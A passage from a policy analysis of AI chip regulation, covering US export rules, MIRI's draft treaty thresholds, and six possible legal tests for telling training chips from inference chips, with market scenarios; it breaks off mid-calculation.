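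How the customer uses the chips also matters. The rule exempts computing power that a customer uses only for a "commercial recommender system", provided the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. The definition does not distinguish between training a recommender and running it. WilmerHale notes that systems that generate new content do not qualify. A Chinese shopping company could therefore rent a thousand H100s abroad to rank its products, but would take the data centre over the limit if it used them for a chatbot.

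Because use can change after a sale, the duties continue after delivery. If a data centre starts giving restricted customers more than 12 million TPP, BIS treats the change as a new transfer of the chips, which needs its own licence. This applies to chips the operator already has, even if it had no part in importing them. Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, according to National Law Review (2026).

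BIS also says that a 2023 rule already covered some of these arrangements. That rule requires a licence to export chips "for" a company headquartered in a restricted country. BIS reminded exporters in May 2026 guidance that this requirement applied even while it was not enforcing the Diffusion Rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). It now adds that a chip is "for" such a company if the company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it advises anyone who broke the rule to report it.

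Lawyers doubt that BIS has the power to regulate remote access to chips. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it that power, the Remote Access Security Act, and that Congress has not passed it. A court could therefore decide that BIS may regulate the movement of chips but not renting them out. The rule also does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported.

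### Duties on foundries and designers

The November rule also changes what chip factories, or foundries, have to check. Since 2025 a foundry has had to presume that a logic chip made with an advanced process is a controlled data-centre chip, unless it can show otherwise. The presumption makes up for a weakness in the "designed or marketed" test, because a foundry can't easily tell what its customer will do with a chip and the customer may lie.

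An April 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) describes three ways to overcome the presumption: BIS can approve the chip's designer, the designer can meet the criteria for an "authorized" designer, or an approved packaging company can vouch for the finished chip. The packaging company can confirm, for example, that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, which it can check without knowing the chip's purpose.

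The November rule narrows these options for designers in China, in many other restricted countries and in five countries that BIS considers likely routes for smuggling: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. These designers now generally need approval or authorisation themselves. A foundry that makes a controlled chip for a designer with neither status needs a licence wherever the chip is going. Holland & Knight notes that designers headquartered in Israel can't qualify as authorised, so those without approval face immediate disruption.

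The same five countries now need licences to receive advanced chips directly. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report that includes each product's TPP and the quantity shipped. Holland & Knight lists a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates.

The rule formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers, 26.9 million TPP allowance and control on model weights. A US company can again send chips to most allies without a licence, but it has to know much more about who will use them.

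### Sixteen H100s

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, have drafted a treaty with a threshold one forty-seventh of the BIS threshold. The treaty would require monitoring of any "covered chip cluster", defined as anything above 16 H100s (about 253,000 TPP), regardless of who owns it, in any country that joins.

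The draft uses "AI chips" broadly to include GPUs, TPUs and other hardware that can be used for the same purpose. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on a job together. Like BIS's "linked data centers", this definition keeps an owner from avoiding the limit by spreading chips over several rooms.

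Sixteen H100s cost $640,000 at $40,000 each, so few private individuals would own a covered cluster. Running at 40 percent of peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would take about nine days to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations, the level at which training becomes subject to supervision under the treaty, and two and a half years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>, the prohibited level. An owner who stays below the chip limit could therefore train a small model in secret, but training a large one would take years.

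Because the treaty counts only arithmetic, it has the same weakness that BIS found in its own rule. An owner could put 106 H20s in one room without exceeding the computing power of 16 H100s. The H20s would have about 10 TB of memory, eight times as much as the H100s and enough to hold the training state of a model with more than 600 billion parameters. They would train it no faster than the 16 H100s, but they could serve a large model to many users or generate rollouts for a training run elsewhere.

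A 2026 proposal would add a memory threshold to the cluster definition. If the threshold were 1,280 GB, the total memory of 16 H100s, a cluster of 14 H20s would reach it. Memory is also harder to do without than computing speed, because the model's weights have to be stored somewhere, while a job with too little computing speed only takes longer.

Ordinary servers can have more than a terabyte of main memory, and training software can move part of the training state there. A memory threshold that counts main memory would cover many database servers, while one that counts only memory attached to AI chips would leave owners free to use main memory for training. The threshold would also cover modest inference systems that can hold a large model but would train one very slowly. Covering more inference hardware would make the treaty harder to evade, but the definition would be worse at separating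 training from inference.

### Why the drafters chose other lines

BIS had little reason to exempt inference chips, because it was trying to restrict inference too. Morrison Foerster describes the purpose of the controls since 2022 as limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can get to "develop and deploy" frontier models. According to Holland & Knight, the preamble to the November rule extends the licence requirement to a customer outside China that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. A chip that could only run models would still be useful for providing them.

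Separating GPUs from custom AI chips would have defeated the purpose more directly. Huawei's Ascend, China's main domestic alternative to Nvidia, is a custom AI chip. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, when BIS announced in May 2025 that it would drop the Diffusion Rule, it warned companies that using certain Ascend chips risked breaking US law. A rule covering only GPUs would have given BIS no basis for that warning, and would have let Google sell TPUs where Nvidia could not sell H100s.

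A chip that could only run existing models would suit the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues well. They chose a threshold on quantity because the chips that run today's models can also train new ones.

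## Possible legal definitions, tested on real chips

A legislature that wanted to sort chips by kind, instead of adding up their computing power, would need a test that an official could apply to a single product. Six plausible criteria are peak performance, the ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth, a limit on interconnect, the maker's declared purpose, a built-in lock, and weights that nobody can rewrite. A useful test would put real chips in the right class, and a laboratory could apply it before sale. The test should also be expensive for makers to design around, and the chip features it relies on should be expensive for owners to undo.

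Peak performance and the ratio can both be calculated from a chip's specifications, and the table gives both for nine AI chips. The ratios for Jalapeño and the TPU 8t assume that each runs half as fast at 8 bits as at 4.

| Chip | Main use, according to its maker | TPP | 8-bit operations per byte of memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 500 | Inference | 80,000 | 360 |
| Jalapeño | Inference | 53,600 | 440 |
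| TPU 8t | Training | 50,400 | 970 |
| TPU 8i | Inference | 40,400 or 80,800 | 590 or 1,170 |
| Ironwood | Both | 36,900 | 630 |
| Trainium3 | Both | 20,100 | 510 |
| H200 | Both | 15,800 | 410 |
| H100 | Both | 15,800 | 590 |
| H20 | Both | 2,370 | 74 |

### Peak performance

US export rules already sort chips by TPP, so officials know how to measure it. TPP separates AI chips from most other hardware fairly well. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced as of 2023. But that total includes the controllers in cars and washing machines, so the estimate is little help in judging harder cases, such as gaming cards. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, has a TPP of about 5,285, more than twice that of the company's H20 AI chip,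 so any TPP threshold low enough to restrict the H20 would also restrict the 4090.

Peak performance is much worse at separating training chips from inference chips. Gupta and Mugazambi give the TPU 8i, which Google built for serving and reasoning, a peak of 10.1 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second:

*TPU 8i: 10,100 trillion × 4 bits = 40,400*

Google's training chip, the TPU 8t, scores 50,400, so a limit near the current export thresholds would treat the two chips alike. A limit of 45,000 would separate them, but it would exempt the H100. O'Gara and colleagues note that frontier developers typically train on more than 100,000 H100s. The 45,000 limit would also restrict OpenAI's Jalapeño and Meta's MTIA 500, two inference chips that score higher than Google's training chip.

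Even the TPU 8i's score is uncertain. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* reports that a pod of 1,152 of these chips performs 11.6 quintillion 8-bit operations per second. That is about 10.1 quadrillion per chip, the number Google's specification gives for 4-bit operations. xpu.pub's *Google TPUv8* infers about the same 8-bit speed from the pod figure. If that speed is right, the 8i's TPP is 80,800, 60 percent higher than the training chip's.

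Equal speeds have a precedent in Ironwood, which ran 4-bit operations at its 8-bit speed because it had no 4-bit circuits. But SemiAnalysis reports that the 8i has native 4-bit support, which makers usually add to double the speed, so the pod figure may simply be mislabeled. An official who relied on published claims could be wrong by a factor of two, but a laboratory could find the actual speed by measuring the chip.

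The formula fits HC1, Taalas's single-model chip, even less well. Taalas hasn't published a peak speed, but its token rate gives an effective one. The built-in model has 8 billion parameters and needs about 2 operations per parameter for each token:

*17,000 tokens per second × 8 billion × 2 = 272 trillion operations per second*

HC1 stores its weights as a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers, so its effective TPP is between 816 and 1,632. That is 5 to 10 percent of the H100's score and below every threshold in the export rules. Yet for a single user, HC1 produces tokens about 20 times as fast as an H100 could with the same model at 4 bits per weight, because the H100 has to fetch the weights from memory.

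The effective speed may also be far below the peak. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each token passes through them in turn. If every layer in HC1 has its own multipliers, most of the multipliers sit idle when the chip serves one user. With enough users, all the layers could work at once and the speed could be up to 32 times as high, which would give a TPP of 26,000 to 52,000. Depending on how the rule defines "peak", HC1 could be exempt from all controls or score higher than an H100.

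It isn't clear what should count as an operation either. A circuit that always multiplies by the same number can be much simpler than an ordinary multiplier. The HNLPU design for hardwired models, for example, needs far fewer multiplications than the formula would count, because it groups the inputs that share a weight. TPP also assumes that a buyer can use a chip's operations for any computation. HC1's operations are useful only for running one model, so its TPP score doesn't measure its ability to train models.

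Makers can design around a performance limit by staying just below it, as Nvidia did with the H20. A limit on performance density makes it harder to replace one large chip with several small ones. But owners can still link many weaker chips, which is why MIRI's draft treaty applies its threshold to a whole cluster.

### The ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth

A ratio test would divide a chip's peak speed by its memory bandwidth and exempt chips with a low result. The test makes engineering sense because training needs a lot of arithmetic and decoding needs a lot of bandwidth. At the Hot Chips conference in 2026, Google's engineers showed the audience the company's two new TPUs without their names and asked which was which. Most people correctly picked the chip with more HBM as the inference chip, according to ServeTheHome, but they may have known the answer, since someone pointed out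 that everyone already had the slides.

An official would have a harder task, because most chips don't come with a sibling for comparison. The TPU 8i shows the problem. If its 8-bit speed is half its 4-bit speed, its ratio is almost identical to that of the H100:

*TPU 8i: 5,050 trillion operations ÷ 8.6 trillion bytes ≈ 590 operations per byte*

*H100: 1,979 trillion operations ÷ 3.35 trillion bytes ≈ 590 operations per byte*

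The test would put a new inference chip in the same class as an older chip that developers use for training. If the 8i is as fast at 8 bits as at 4, the result is worse, because its ratio rises to 1,170, above the training chip's 970. With the lower ratio for the 8i, a cut-off of 800 would separate Google's two chips, but it would also exempt the H100, Trainium3 and Ironwood. Google Cloud offers Ironwood for large-scale training as well as inference.

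A lower cut-off would misclassify different chips. At 500, the law would restrict the H100 but exempt the H200, which has the same arithmetic speed and more memory bandwidth, so it should train models at least as well. The law would also exempt Meta's MTIA 300, a chip for training recommendation models with a ratio of about 200, and the MTIA 500, which Meta intends mainly for inference but which performs about five times as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100.

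This would give chipmakers an odd incentive, because they could get an exemption without giving up any training performance. Nvidia could have brought the H100 below 500 by adding 18 percent more memory bandwidth, which would have made the chip more useful to every customer.

The definition would also have to say which memory counts. Chips such as Amazon's Trainium3SR keep weights in SRAM, which is far faster than HBM, and almost every other AI chip has some SRAM. If the law counted all memory, a maker could lower a chip's ratio by adding a small amount of very fast memory that contributed little to the chip's work.

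SRAM capacity relative to computing speed separates Google's two chips more clearly, but Ironwood falls closer to the 8i, the inference chip. The 8i has 38 megabytes for each quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, Ironwood has 28, and the 8t has 10.

A legislature could combine the ratio with a ceiling on performance, so that only slow chips with a low ratio were exempt. The H20 would qualify, and the H200 and MTIA 500 would not. The ceiling would then determine whether most chips were exempt, and it would have the same weakness as before, since a thousand H20s can still complete a large training run in a few months. The owner of an exempt chip would not have to modify it to train on it, because a low ratio slows training but doesn't prevent it.

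### Limits on interconnect

Frontier training needs fast links between many chips, so the law could restrict how fast a chip exchanges data or how many chips can work together. Link speed is easy to measure. Unlike a performance limit, a link-speed test would exempt the RTX 4090, a gaming card without the fast links that join data-centre GPUs, while still covering the H20.

But link speed doesn't separate Google's training chip from its inference chip. Both can exchange 19.2 terabits per second, more than twice the H100's 7.2. Serving large mixture-of-experts models to users also requires fast links. And a moderate limit on link speed does little to prevent training, since DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, whose links were slowed to comply with the October 2022 export rule.

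The number of chips in a pod is a better guide. An 8t pod has up to 9,600 chips and an 8i pod up to 1,152. The US came close to using this difference in Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which required reports on computing clusters that exceeded both 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second and 100 gigabits per second of networking, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

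By that measure, a full 8t pod would be just above the limit, at 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> 4-bit operations per second, and an 8i pod would be at about a ninth of the limit. The order didn't specify how many bits each operation had to use, however, and the 8t pod would fall below the limit if measured at 8 bits. The exempt 8i pod could reach 10<sup>24</sup> training operations, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, in about 11 days.

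Developers also train across several pods. Google's network gives each 8t chip about 400 gigabits per second outside its pod, according to xpu.pub, or roughly a fiftieth of its bandwidth inside the pod. Gupta and Mugazambi nevertheless claim near-linear scaling across more than 134,000 chips. A law that restricted only the fast links inside a pod would leave this slower network unrestricted.

A limit on the slower network would have to be severe. In the 70-billion-parameter example, each copy of the model sends almost 280 GB of gradients at every step. Sending them would take 90 seconds at 25 gigabits per second, the figure that MIRI's draft treaty uses to decide whether servers belong to one cluster. An 8i pod could do the arithmetic for the whole step in less than two seconds, so ordinary training across such pods would spend nearly all its time waiting for data.

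The pods would also have to be small, because a single 8i pod is a powerful training machine. Six TPU 8i chips have about the same TPP as 16 H100s, which is the treaty's limit for an unmonitored cluster. They have enough memory to hold a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits, but they would probably serve it inefficiently, because a mixture-of-experts model leaves nearly all of a small server's arithmetic capacity idle. A cap low enough to prevent frontier training would therefore waste most of the hardware that serves frontier models.

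O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to build such a cap into hardware. In a "fixed set", the factory assembles chips into a pod and lets them communicate quickly only with one another. With an "adjustable cap", each chip has a cryptographic identity and can exchange data with only an approved number of others, and a regulator can raise or lower that number. The adjustable version suits a treaty better because a government could relax it for a licensed training run.

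O'Gara and colleagues leave problems with both designs unsolved. Chips in large clusters often fail, so operators must be able to replace them without creating a way to add extra ones. An attacker who compromised only a few chips might undermine the limit for a whole cluster. Developers are also getting better at training over slow connections between distant sites, which would weaken any cap that depends on fast links.

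### The maker's declared purpose

The law could instead classify chips by what the maker designed or marketed them for. US export rules already do this by treating Nvidia's L40S, a data-centre product, more strictly than the RTX 4090, which uses the same die design. No test of the silicon could easily distinguish the two. A rule meant to spare gamers may therefore work better if it relies on declared purpose instead of laboratory measurements.

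A definition based on the maker's declared purpose would not separate training chips from inference chips, even if makers were honest. Google first presented Ironwood as an inference chip and later offered it for training as well. It now recommends the TPU 8i for reinforcement learning, which is a stage of training. None of these descriptions is false, so a penalty for false declarations would not help.

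The TPU 8tx is the clearest case because it contains Google's training silicon, yet Google markets it mainly for confidential inference. If the law exempted inference products, Google could exempt that silicon just by selling it in this system.

Owners would not need to convert the hardware either. Vahdat lists MaxText among the software that both the 8t and the 8i support, and Google Cloud describes MaxText as a reference implementation for pre-training language models. Google therefore supplies training software for its inference chip, though this support does not establish how efficiently the software runs on the 8i.

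A maker can back up its declaration with a contract. Nvidia's licence terms restrict the use of gaming cards in data centres, which also protects sales of its more expensive products. But O'Gara and colleagues report that some customers have breached the terms by buying large numbers of gaming cards and connecting them to train AI. Using gaming cards can save a lot of money, and some of these buyers may also have wanted to avoid export controls. A statute would carry heavier penalties than a licence agreement, but inspectors would still have to find out how buyers used the cards.

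### A lock in firmware or hardware

A chip could contain a mechanism that stops it from doing unapproved work. The law could then leave general-purpose hardware on the market and regulate permission to use it.

Nvidia has tried a lock of this kind for a different purpose. In February 2021 it released the RTX 3060, a gaming card that detected Ethereum cryptocurrency mining and cut the mining speed by about half, to leave more cards for gamers. By May 2022, miners could run nearly all the restricted cards at full speed. Ethereum ended mining four months later, so the limiter hindered miners for much of the time that it mattered. But it was a commercial measure aimed at miners, and a lock on AI training might have to withstand a government's attempts to break it.

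The simplest version for AI is firmware licensing, in which the low-level software that controls a chip could require a cryptographic licence from a regulator before the chip would work. In the scheme that O'Gara and colleagues call offline licensing, each licence expires after a set amount of computation, so the regulator can disable a chip by refusing to renew it. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) describes firmware as the fastest way to introduce a hardware-backed off-switch, because it can use security features that chips already have, but warns that it could be vulnerable to physical attacks on a single point of failure.

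His proposed solution is to put thousands of small "security blocks" throughout the chip. Each one controls a minor but necessary function, such as part of the addition circuitry or a switch that routes data. The licensing process has five steps:

1. The block generates a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip's owner sends the number to the regulator.
3. If the regulator approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
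4. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
5. Every operation reduces the allowance, and at zero the block stops the function it controls.

The allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a regulator doesn't need to send an "off" signal, which might never reach a smuggled chip in a shielded building. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100's transistors.

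He aims mainly to stop a well-funded group, such as a secret project with $1 billion, from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. Resisting a national government is a more ambitious goal, because a government might help design or manufacture the chips, or know of secret weaknesses in the cryptography. The scheme depends on keeping the regulator's signing keys safe. Anyone who stole them could license every chip, and if all the keys were destroyed, every chip would permanently stop working. Inspectors would also have to audit the final design and take apart a sample of finished chips to check for hidden changes. Petrie does not address who should decide which uses to approve.

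A law that separates training from inference faces a further difficulty, because the blocks count operations but can't detect their purpose. Ordinary language model inference typically uses about 10 percent of a chip's arithmetic capacity, while training might use 40 percent. A licence that covered 44 days of ordinary inference on an 8i pod would therefore also cover about 11 days of training, enough to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A licence based on ordinary inference would slow training by a factor of about four but not prevent it.

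To do better, the lock would have to recognise training. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model, using signals such as power consumption and memory traffic. Those results come from data centres where nobody was trying to hide anything, and no one has systematically tested the classifiers on training disguised as other work. A 5 percent error rate would also be high for an automatic lock. If the same rate held for lawful jobs, the lock would stop 500 of every 10,000 by mistake.

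Attestation avoids this guesswork by identifying the program instead of the pattern of work. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains how it works in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a computer that even the machine's operator can't read. As the machine starts, it computes a short fingerprint of each piece of software it loads. It then signs the fingerprints with a key that is unique to the chip and certified by the manufacturer. An inspector elsewhere can check the signature and compare the fingerprints with those of an approved program.

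Attestation by itself only provides evidence. Combined with licensing, it could restrict what chips run, because the regulator could withhold licences from chips that don't report an approved program. If the only approved program were an inference engine with no code for the backward pass, the chips could not run a training step.

That would still allow a large part of reinforcement learning. Developers generate rollouts with the same software that serves customers, so a chip limited to that software could spend all its time generating rollouts for a training run elsewhere. To prevent this, the regulator would also have to approve the weights, so that the chip could not load an updated model without permission. The result would be close to a single-model chip, except that changing the model would require a new approval instead of new silicon.

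Companies already have commercial reasons to build much of this. Gloria Z cites Apple, WhatsApp and Google, which use attestation to show customers that nobody at the company can read their data. The TPU 8tx brings confidential computing to Google's training chips, and Nvidia's H100 also supports it. But the same technology can hide work from an inspector, so a regulator would need a legal right to see the attestations.

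Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem is that the hardware is hard to audit. An attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip that signs it, and a government would have reason to doubt a chip from a rival country. Frontier models are also too large for one TEE, TEE support is less mature for GPUs than for CPUs, and inspectors would have to examine the approved software without exposing the developer's trade secrets. Even a genuine attestation shows only what the machine loaded, so someone would still have to check that the program does what its developer claims.

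The lock would also take years to develop and deploy. Petrie's design relies on counting operations on the chip. Ansari rates the feasibility of 20 hardware mechanisms and lists this on-chip metering among those that still need research and development. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another 4 years for enough chips to have them. On that estimate, a lock begun now would take effect in about five and a half to eight years, and chips sold in the meantime would not have it.

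The H100 already has counters that track operations and data traffic, and a regulator could use them much sooner. But Ansari considers them the weakest option against an adversary, because Nvidia designed them for debugging. They might be good enough for domestic regulation of cooperative companies. For treaties, he argues that hardware only needs to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, not prevent it. That goal is more realistic, but it requires inspectors who can visit the chips and governments that will act on what they find.

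### Weights that cannot be rewritten

Under the remaining test, a chip passes if its arithmetic circuits can use only the weights built in at the factory. Of the commercial chips in this comparison, only HC1 would pass, because its weights are printed in its wiring. The others, including the TPU 8i, Jalapeño and Amazon's Trainium3SR, read weights from memory that the owner can change.

This is the only one of the six tests that relies on a chip being physically unable to train. The owner of an HC1 can't convert it with new software, and can't realistically rewire billions of connections inside a finished chip. The chip also can't generate rollouts for a model that is still learning, because it can't load the updated weights.

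A laboratory would need access to the chip's design to apply the test, since measuring speed would not be enough. It could check the masks or examine a sample chip to confirm that the weights are fixed. To identify the model, it could give the chip a set of prompts and compare the answers with those from a compressed version of the approved model. The original would not do, because HC1's 3-bit and 6-bit weights produce slightly different answers.

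HC1 has SRAM for adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust the built-in model, so a law that banned all rewritable weights would ban the product it was meant to allow. Limiting rewritable weights to 1 percent of the built-in weights sounds reasonable. For a layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that limit would permit an adapter with a rank of about 20, enough to change the model's style or specialise it for a profession.

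The same percentage would allow too much rewritable capacity in a large model. One percent of a trillion parameters is 10 billion, more than the whole model in HC1. A maker could include that much, along with the circuits to use it, and the exempt product would then contain a programmable AI chip. The law would therefore also need an absolute limit, and it should apply to everything in the package. AMD, which now owns Taalas, plans systems that combine Taalas's technology with AMD's Instinct GPUs. Such a system could train models even if part of it had fixed weights.

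Gloria Z, writing in June 2026 as a fellow in MIRI's technical governance programme, rejected fixed-weight chips, arguing that they are theoretically possible but would restrict their owners too much and require custom manufacturing. Developers release models frequently and change their architecture, and demand for each model varies, so the industry needs flexible hardware.

Some of this was already out of date. Taalas had released HC1 four months earlier, so chips of this kind were no longer just theoretical. The manufacturing is also less customized than the argument implies, because Taalas says it changes only two metal layers for each model. AMD later bought the company for up to about $2.9 billion, which suggests commercial interest in the technology.

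But AMD may want Taalas's circuits for programmable chips, so the purchase doesn't refute the main point. HC1 runs a small model from 2024. No frontier developer has said it will build its flagship model into silicon, and the chips would pay for themselves only if the model stayed in heavy use long enough. Gloria Z's objection therefore remains convincing for frontier models, while small models in stable products are a more plausible market.

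A law based on this test would sort chips accurately, but for now it would leave almost the entire AI industry in the restricted class. It could work as an exemption, with lighter duties for anyone who uses single-model chips. As a general rule for inference, it would require companies to replace nearly all the hardware they now use to serve their models.

### The six tests compared

The table shows how well each test meets the four requirements. The entries for locks refer to designs that nobody has yet put into a commercial AI chip.

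| Test | Measurable before sale | Sorts real chips correctly | Hard for makers to design around | Hard for owners to convert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak performance | Yes | Separates AI chips from most computers, but not training chips from inference chips | Partly, if combined with a density limit | No, because owners can link weaker chips |
| Ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth | Yes | No. A cut-off of 500 restricts the H100 and exempts the H200 | No, because extra bandwidth is enough | No, because exempt chips can already train |
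| Interconnect limit | Yes for link speed, harder for a cap on cluster size | Separates some gaming cards from data-centre chips, but not the TPU 8t from the 8i | Partly | Partly, but less as training over slow links improves |
| Declared purpose | No | Separates gaming cards from data-centre cards, but not training chips from inference chips | No, because makers can change the label | No |
| Lock in firmware or hardware | Its presence, but not its strength | Possibly, if the lock can identify the program and the weights | Yes, if inspectors can audit the design | Unproven, and weakest for firmware |
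| Weights that cannot be rewritten | Yes, with access to the design | Yes, but nearly all current AI chips are in the restricted class | Yes, with an absolute limit on rewritable weights | Yes |

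## What specialisation does to the feasibility of compute regulation

Today, the only legal test that reliably picks out training hardware would restrict almost every AI chip. That could change as the chip market develops. Programmable chips might continue to handle both training and inference. Training might instead move to custom AI chips, while GPUs return to graphics and scientific computing. Or chips built to run a single model might take over much of inference, while training stays on programmable chips. Each outcome would make some parts of a regulator's job easier and others harder.

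### Programmable chips keep doing both jobs

The present situation suits a simple law. Legislators need to define only one class, AI chips above some level of performance, and makers can't escape the law by calling a product an inference chip. *AI chips*, an overview of data from the research institute Epoch AI, describes a database of more than 180 AI accelerators, and a formula such as TPP can rank all of them.

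The regulator loses any easy way to leave inference unregulated, because every large inference site could also train models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. During that year OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between serving customers and research and development. If it switched the serving half to training at 40 percent of peak 8-bit speed, those chips would perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in about 24 minutes. Monthly inspections would be unlikely to catch that.

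Research computing is also hard to classify. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research computing for experiments rather than final training runs, and Epoch AI finds the same pattern at other developers. A law against large training runs would still allow many of these experiments, even though developers use them to learn how to train the next model.

### Training moves to custom AI chips

If GPUs went back to being used for graphics and science, a regulator could exempt climate scientists as easily as gamers. The restricted chips would mostly belong to a few large companies that have legal staff and are easy to locate.

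Exempting GPUs from regulation would be safe only if they became worse at training, and not if developers merely preferred other chips. If Nvidia kept the matrix-multiplication circuits and fast links in the GPUs it sold to laboratories, a developer who couldn't get TPUs would buy those GPUs instead. The exemption would then be unsafe because it would increase demand for GPUs as training chips.

So far there is no sign of such a retreat. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, a chart of shipments by computing power, gives Nvidia 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, or 65.5 percent of the total. Google had 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000. Google's TPU shipments had grown to 2 million H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. But the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing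 about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate the whole market would have reached about 9 million, leaving the TPU's share at about 22 percent, the same as at the end of 2025. Custom chips seem to be growing only about as fast as the market.

### Much inference moves to single-model chips

Single-model chips would make a pause in training less disruptive, since existing services could continue on hardware that cannot train. They would also let a regulator examine each model before its chip is made. A developer can load new weights onto a GPU in private, but to get a single-model chip it must order masks from a factory, and a law could require approval at that point.

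An exemption for single-model chips, though meant to help with a pause, could speed up training by freeing the programmable chips that had been serving models. If OpenAI moved all its serving to single-model chips, it would free programmable hardware equal to about 870,000 H100s. Unless the law made OpenAI register, lock or scrap that hardware, the switch would roughly double the computing power it could devote to research and training.

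A dangerous model would also be harder to withdraw if it were printed into chips. A company can delete weights from its servers in an afternoon, but if it had sold a million chips containing the model, the chips would have to be collected. An adapter could adjust the model's behaviour, but the chip's owner might be able to remove the adapter. Regulators would therefore have to be much more confident in a model before allowing it to be printed into chips than before allowing a company to offer it on a website.

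### Factories and memory makers

More companies are designing AI chips, which gives officials more products to examine, but most of these designs still depend on the same few suppliers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that TSMC makes the processor silicon for the leading US designs and then joins it to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a step called advanced packaging. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the HBM. Design work is concentrated too. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom ships the TPU 8i and has begun shipping OpenAI's first chip, and Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* also lists custom chips for Meta.

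Which component a rule should target depends on who else uses it. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used only about 11 percent of the world's leading-edge processor wafers in 2024 and 2025. Most of the rest went into phones, personal computers and other products. The same four companies used 80 to 85 percent of TSMC's advanced packaging after it expanded in 2025, and nearly all the world's HBM in the second half of that year. So a limit on wafers would also affect phone and computer makers, while a limit on HBM or packaging would fall almost entirely on AI.

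Regulators could use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to draw the first of the three legal lines, between AI chips and other processors, without relying on how chips are marketed. If packaging companies had to report every processor they joined to HBM, the reports would cover nearly all data-centre AI chips and leave out gaming cards, which use cheaper memory. They would also include scientists' GPUs. The reports would not separate training chips from inference chips, since Google's inference chip has more HBM than its training chip.

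A rule that counts HBM would miss chips without it, including Amazon's Trainium3SR, which could probably train a model slowly, and HC1, which can't train one. TSMC made HC1, so a rule applied at the foundry would still cover it, but the foundry would have to understand the chip's design.

BIS already uses this control point by imposing duties on foundries and packagers. Much of the supply chain is in Taiwan and South Korea, and the United States reaches it through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to some goods made abroad with American technology. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept this rule's worldwide scope for advanced chips in November 2026. A treaty that relied on the rule would depend on whoever runs the US Commerce Department, so Taiwan and South Korea would need obligations of their own.

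### Chips that are never sold

Google, Meta and OpenAI design chips mainly for their own use. Export rules don't apply to the chips that stay in the United States, and a rule on retail sales wouldn't either. But Google does pay partners such as Broadcom for the finished chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses that payment as the TPU's price. A law could require the partner to report each delivery. The government would then know how many chips Google has, but not what Google does with them.

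Duties on how chips are used therefore have to apply at the data centre, which is realistic because a few companies own most of the computing power. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But owners and users are often different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent it from cloud providers, so a law that applied only to owners would not cover them. The law would have to require data centre operators to report their large customers, and place duties on those customers too.

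Regulators could also measure a facility's electrical power, which works for any kind of chip. A data centre can hide the design of its processors more easily than its grid connection. But chips do more computing per watt every year. OpenAI has disclosed that its computing used about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Dividing these figures by Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's computing capacity gives about 1,900, 1,550 and 1,090 watts per H100-equivalent. A power limit set in 2023 would therefore have allowed almost 80 percent more computing two years later. Officials could use power consumption to find facilities and then count the chips inside them.

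### The chips already installed

A new legal split would apply to chips made after it took effect, and the programmable ones already running would remain. How many are there? Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were operating if installation takes one quarter. Voronoi's figures add up to 4.5 million for the last quarter of 2025. If sales then grew at the 2.5-fold yearly rate, the four quarters of 2026 come to:

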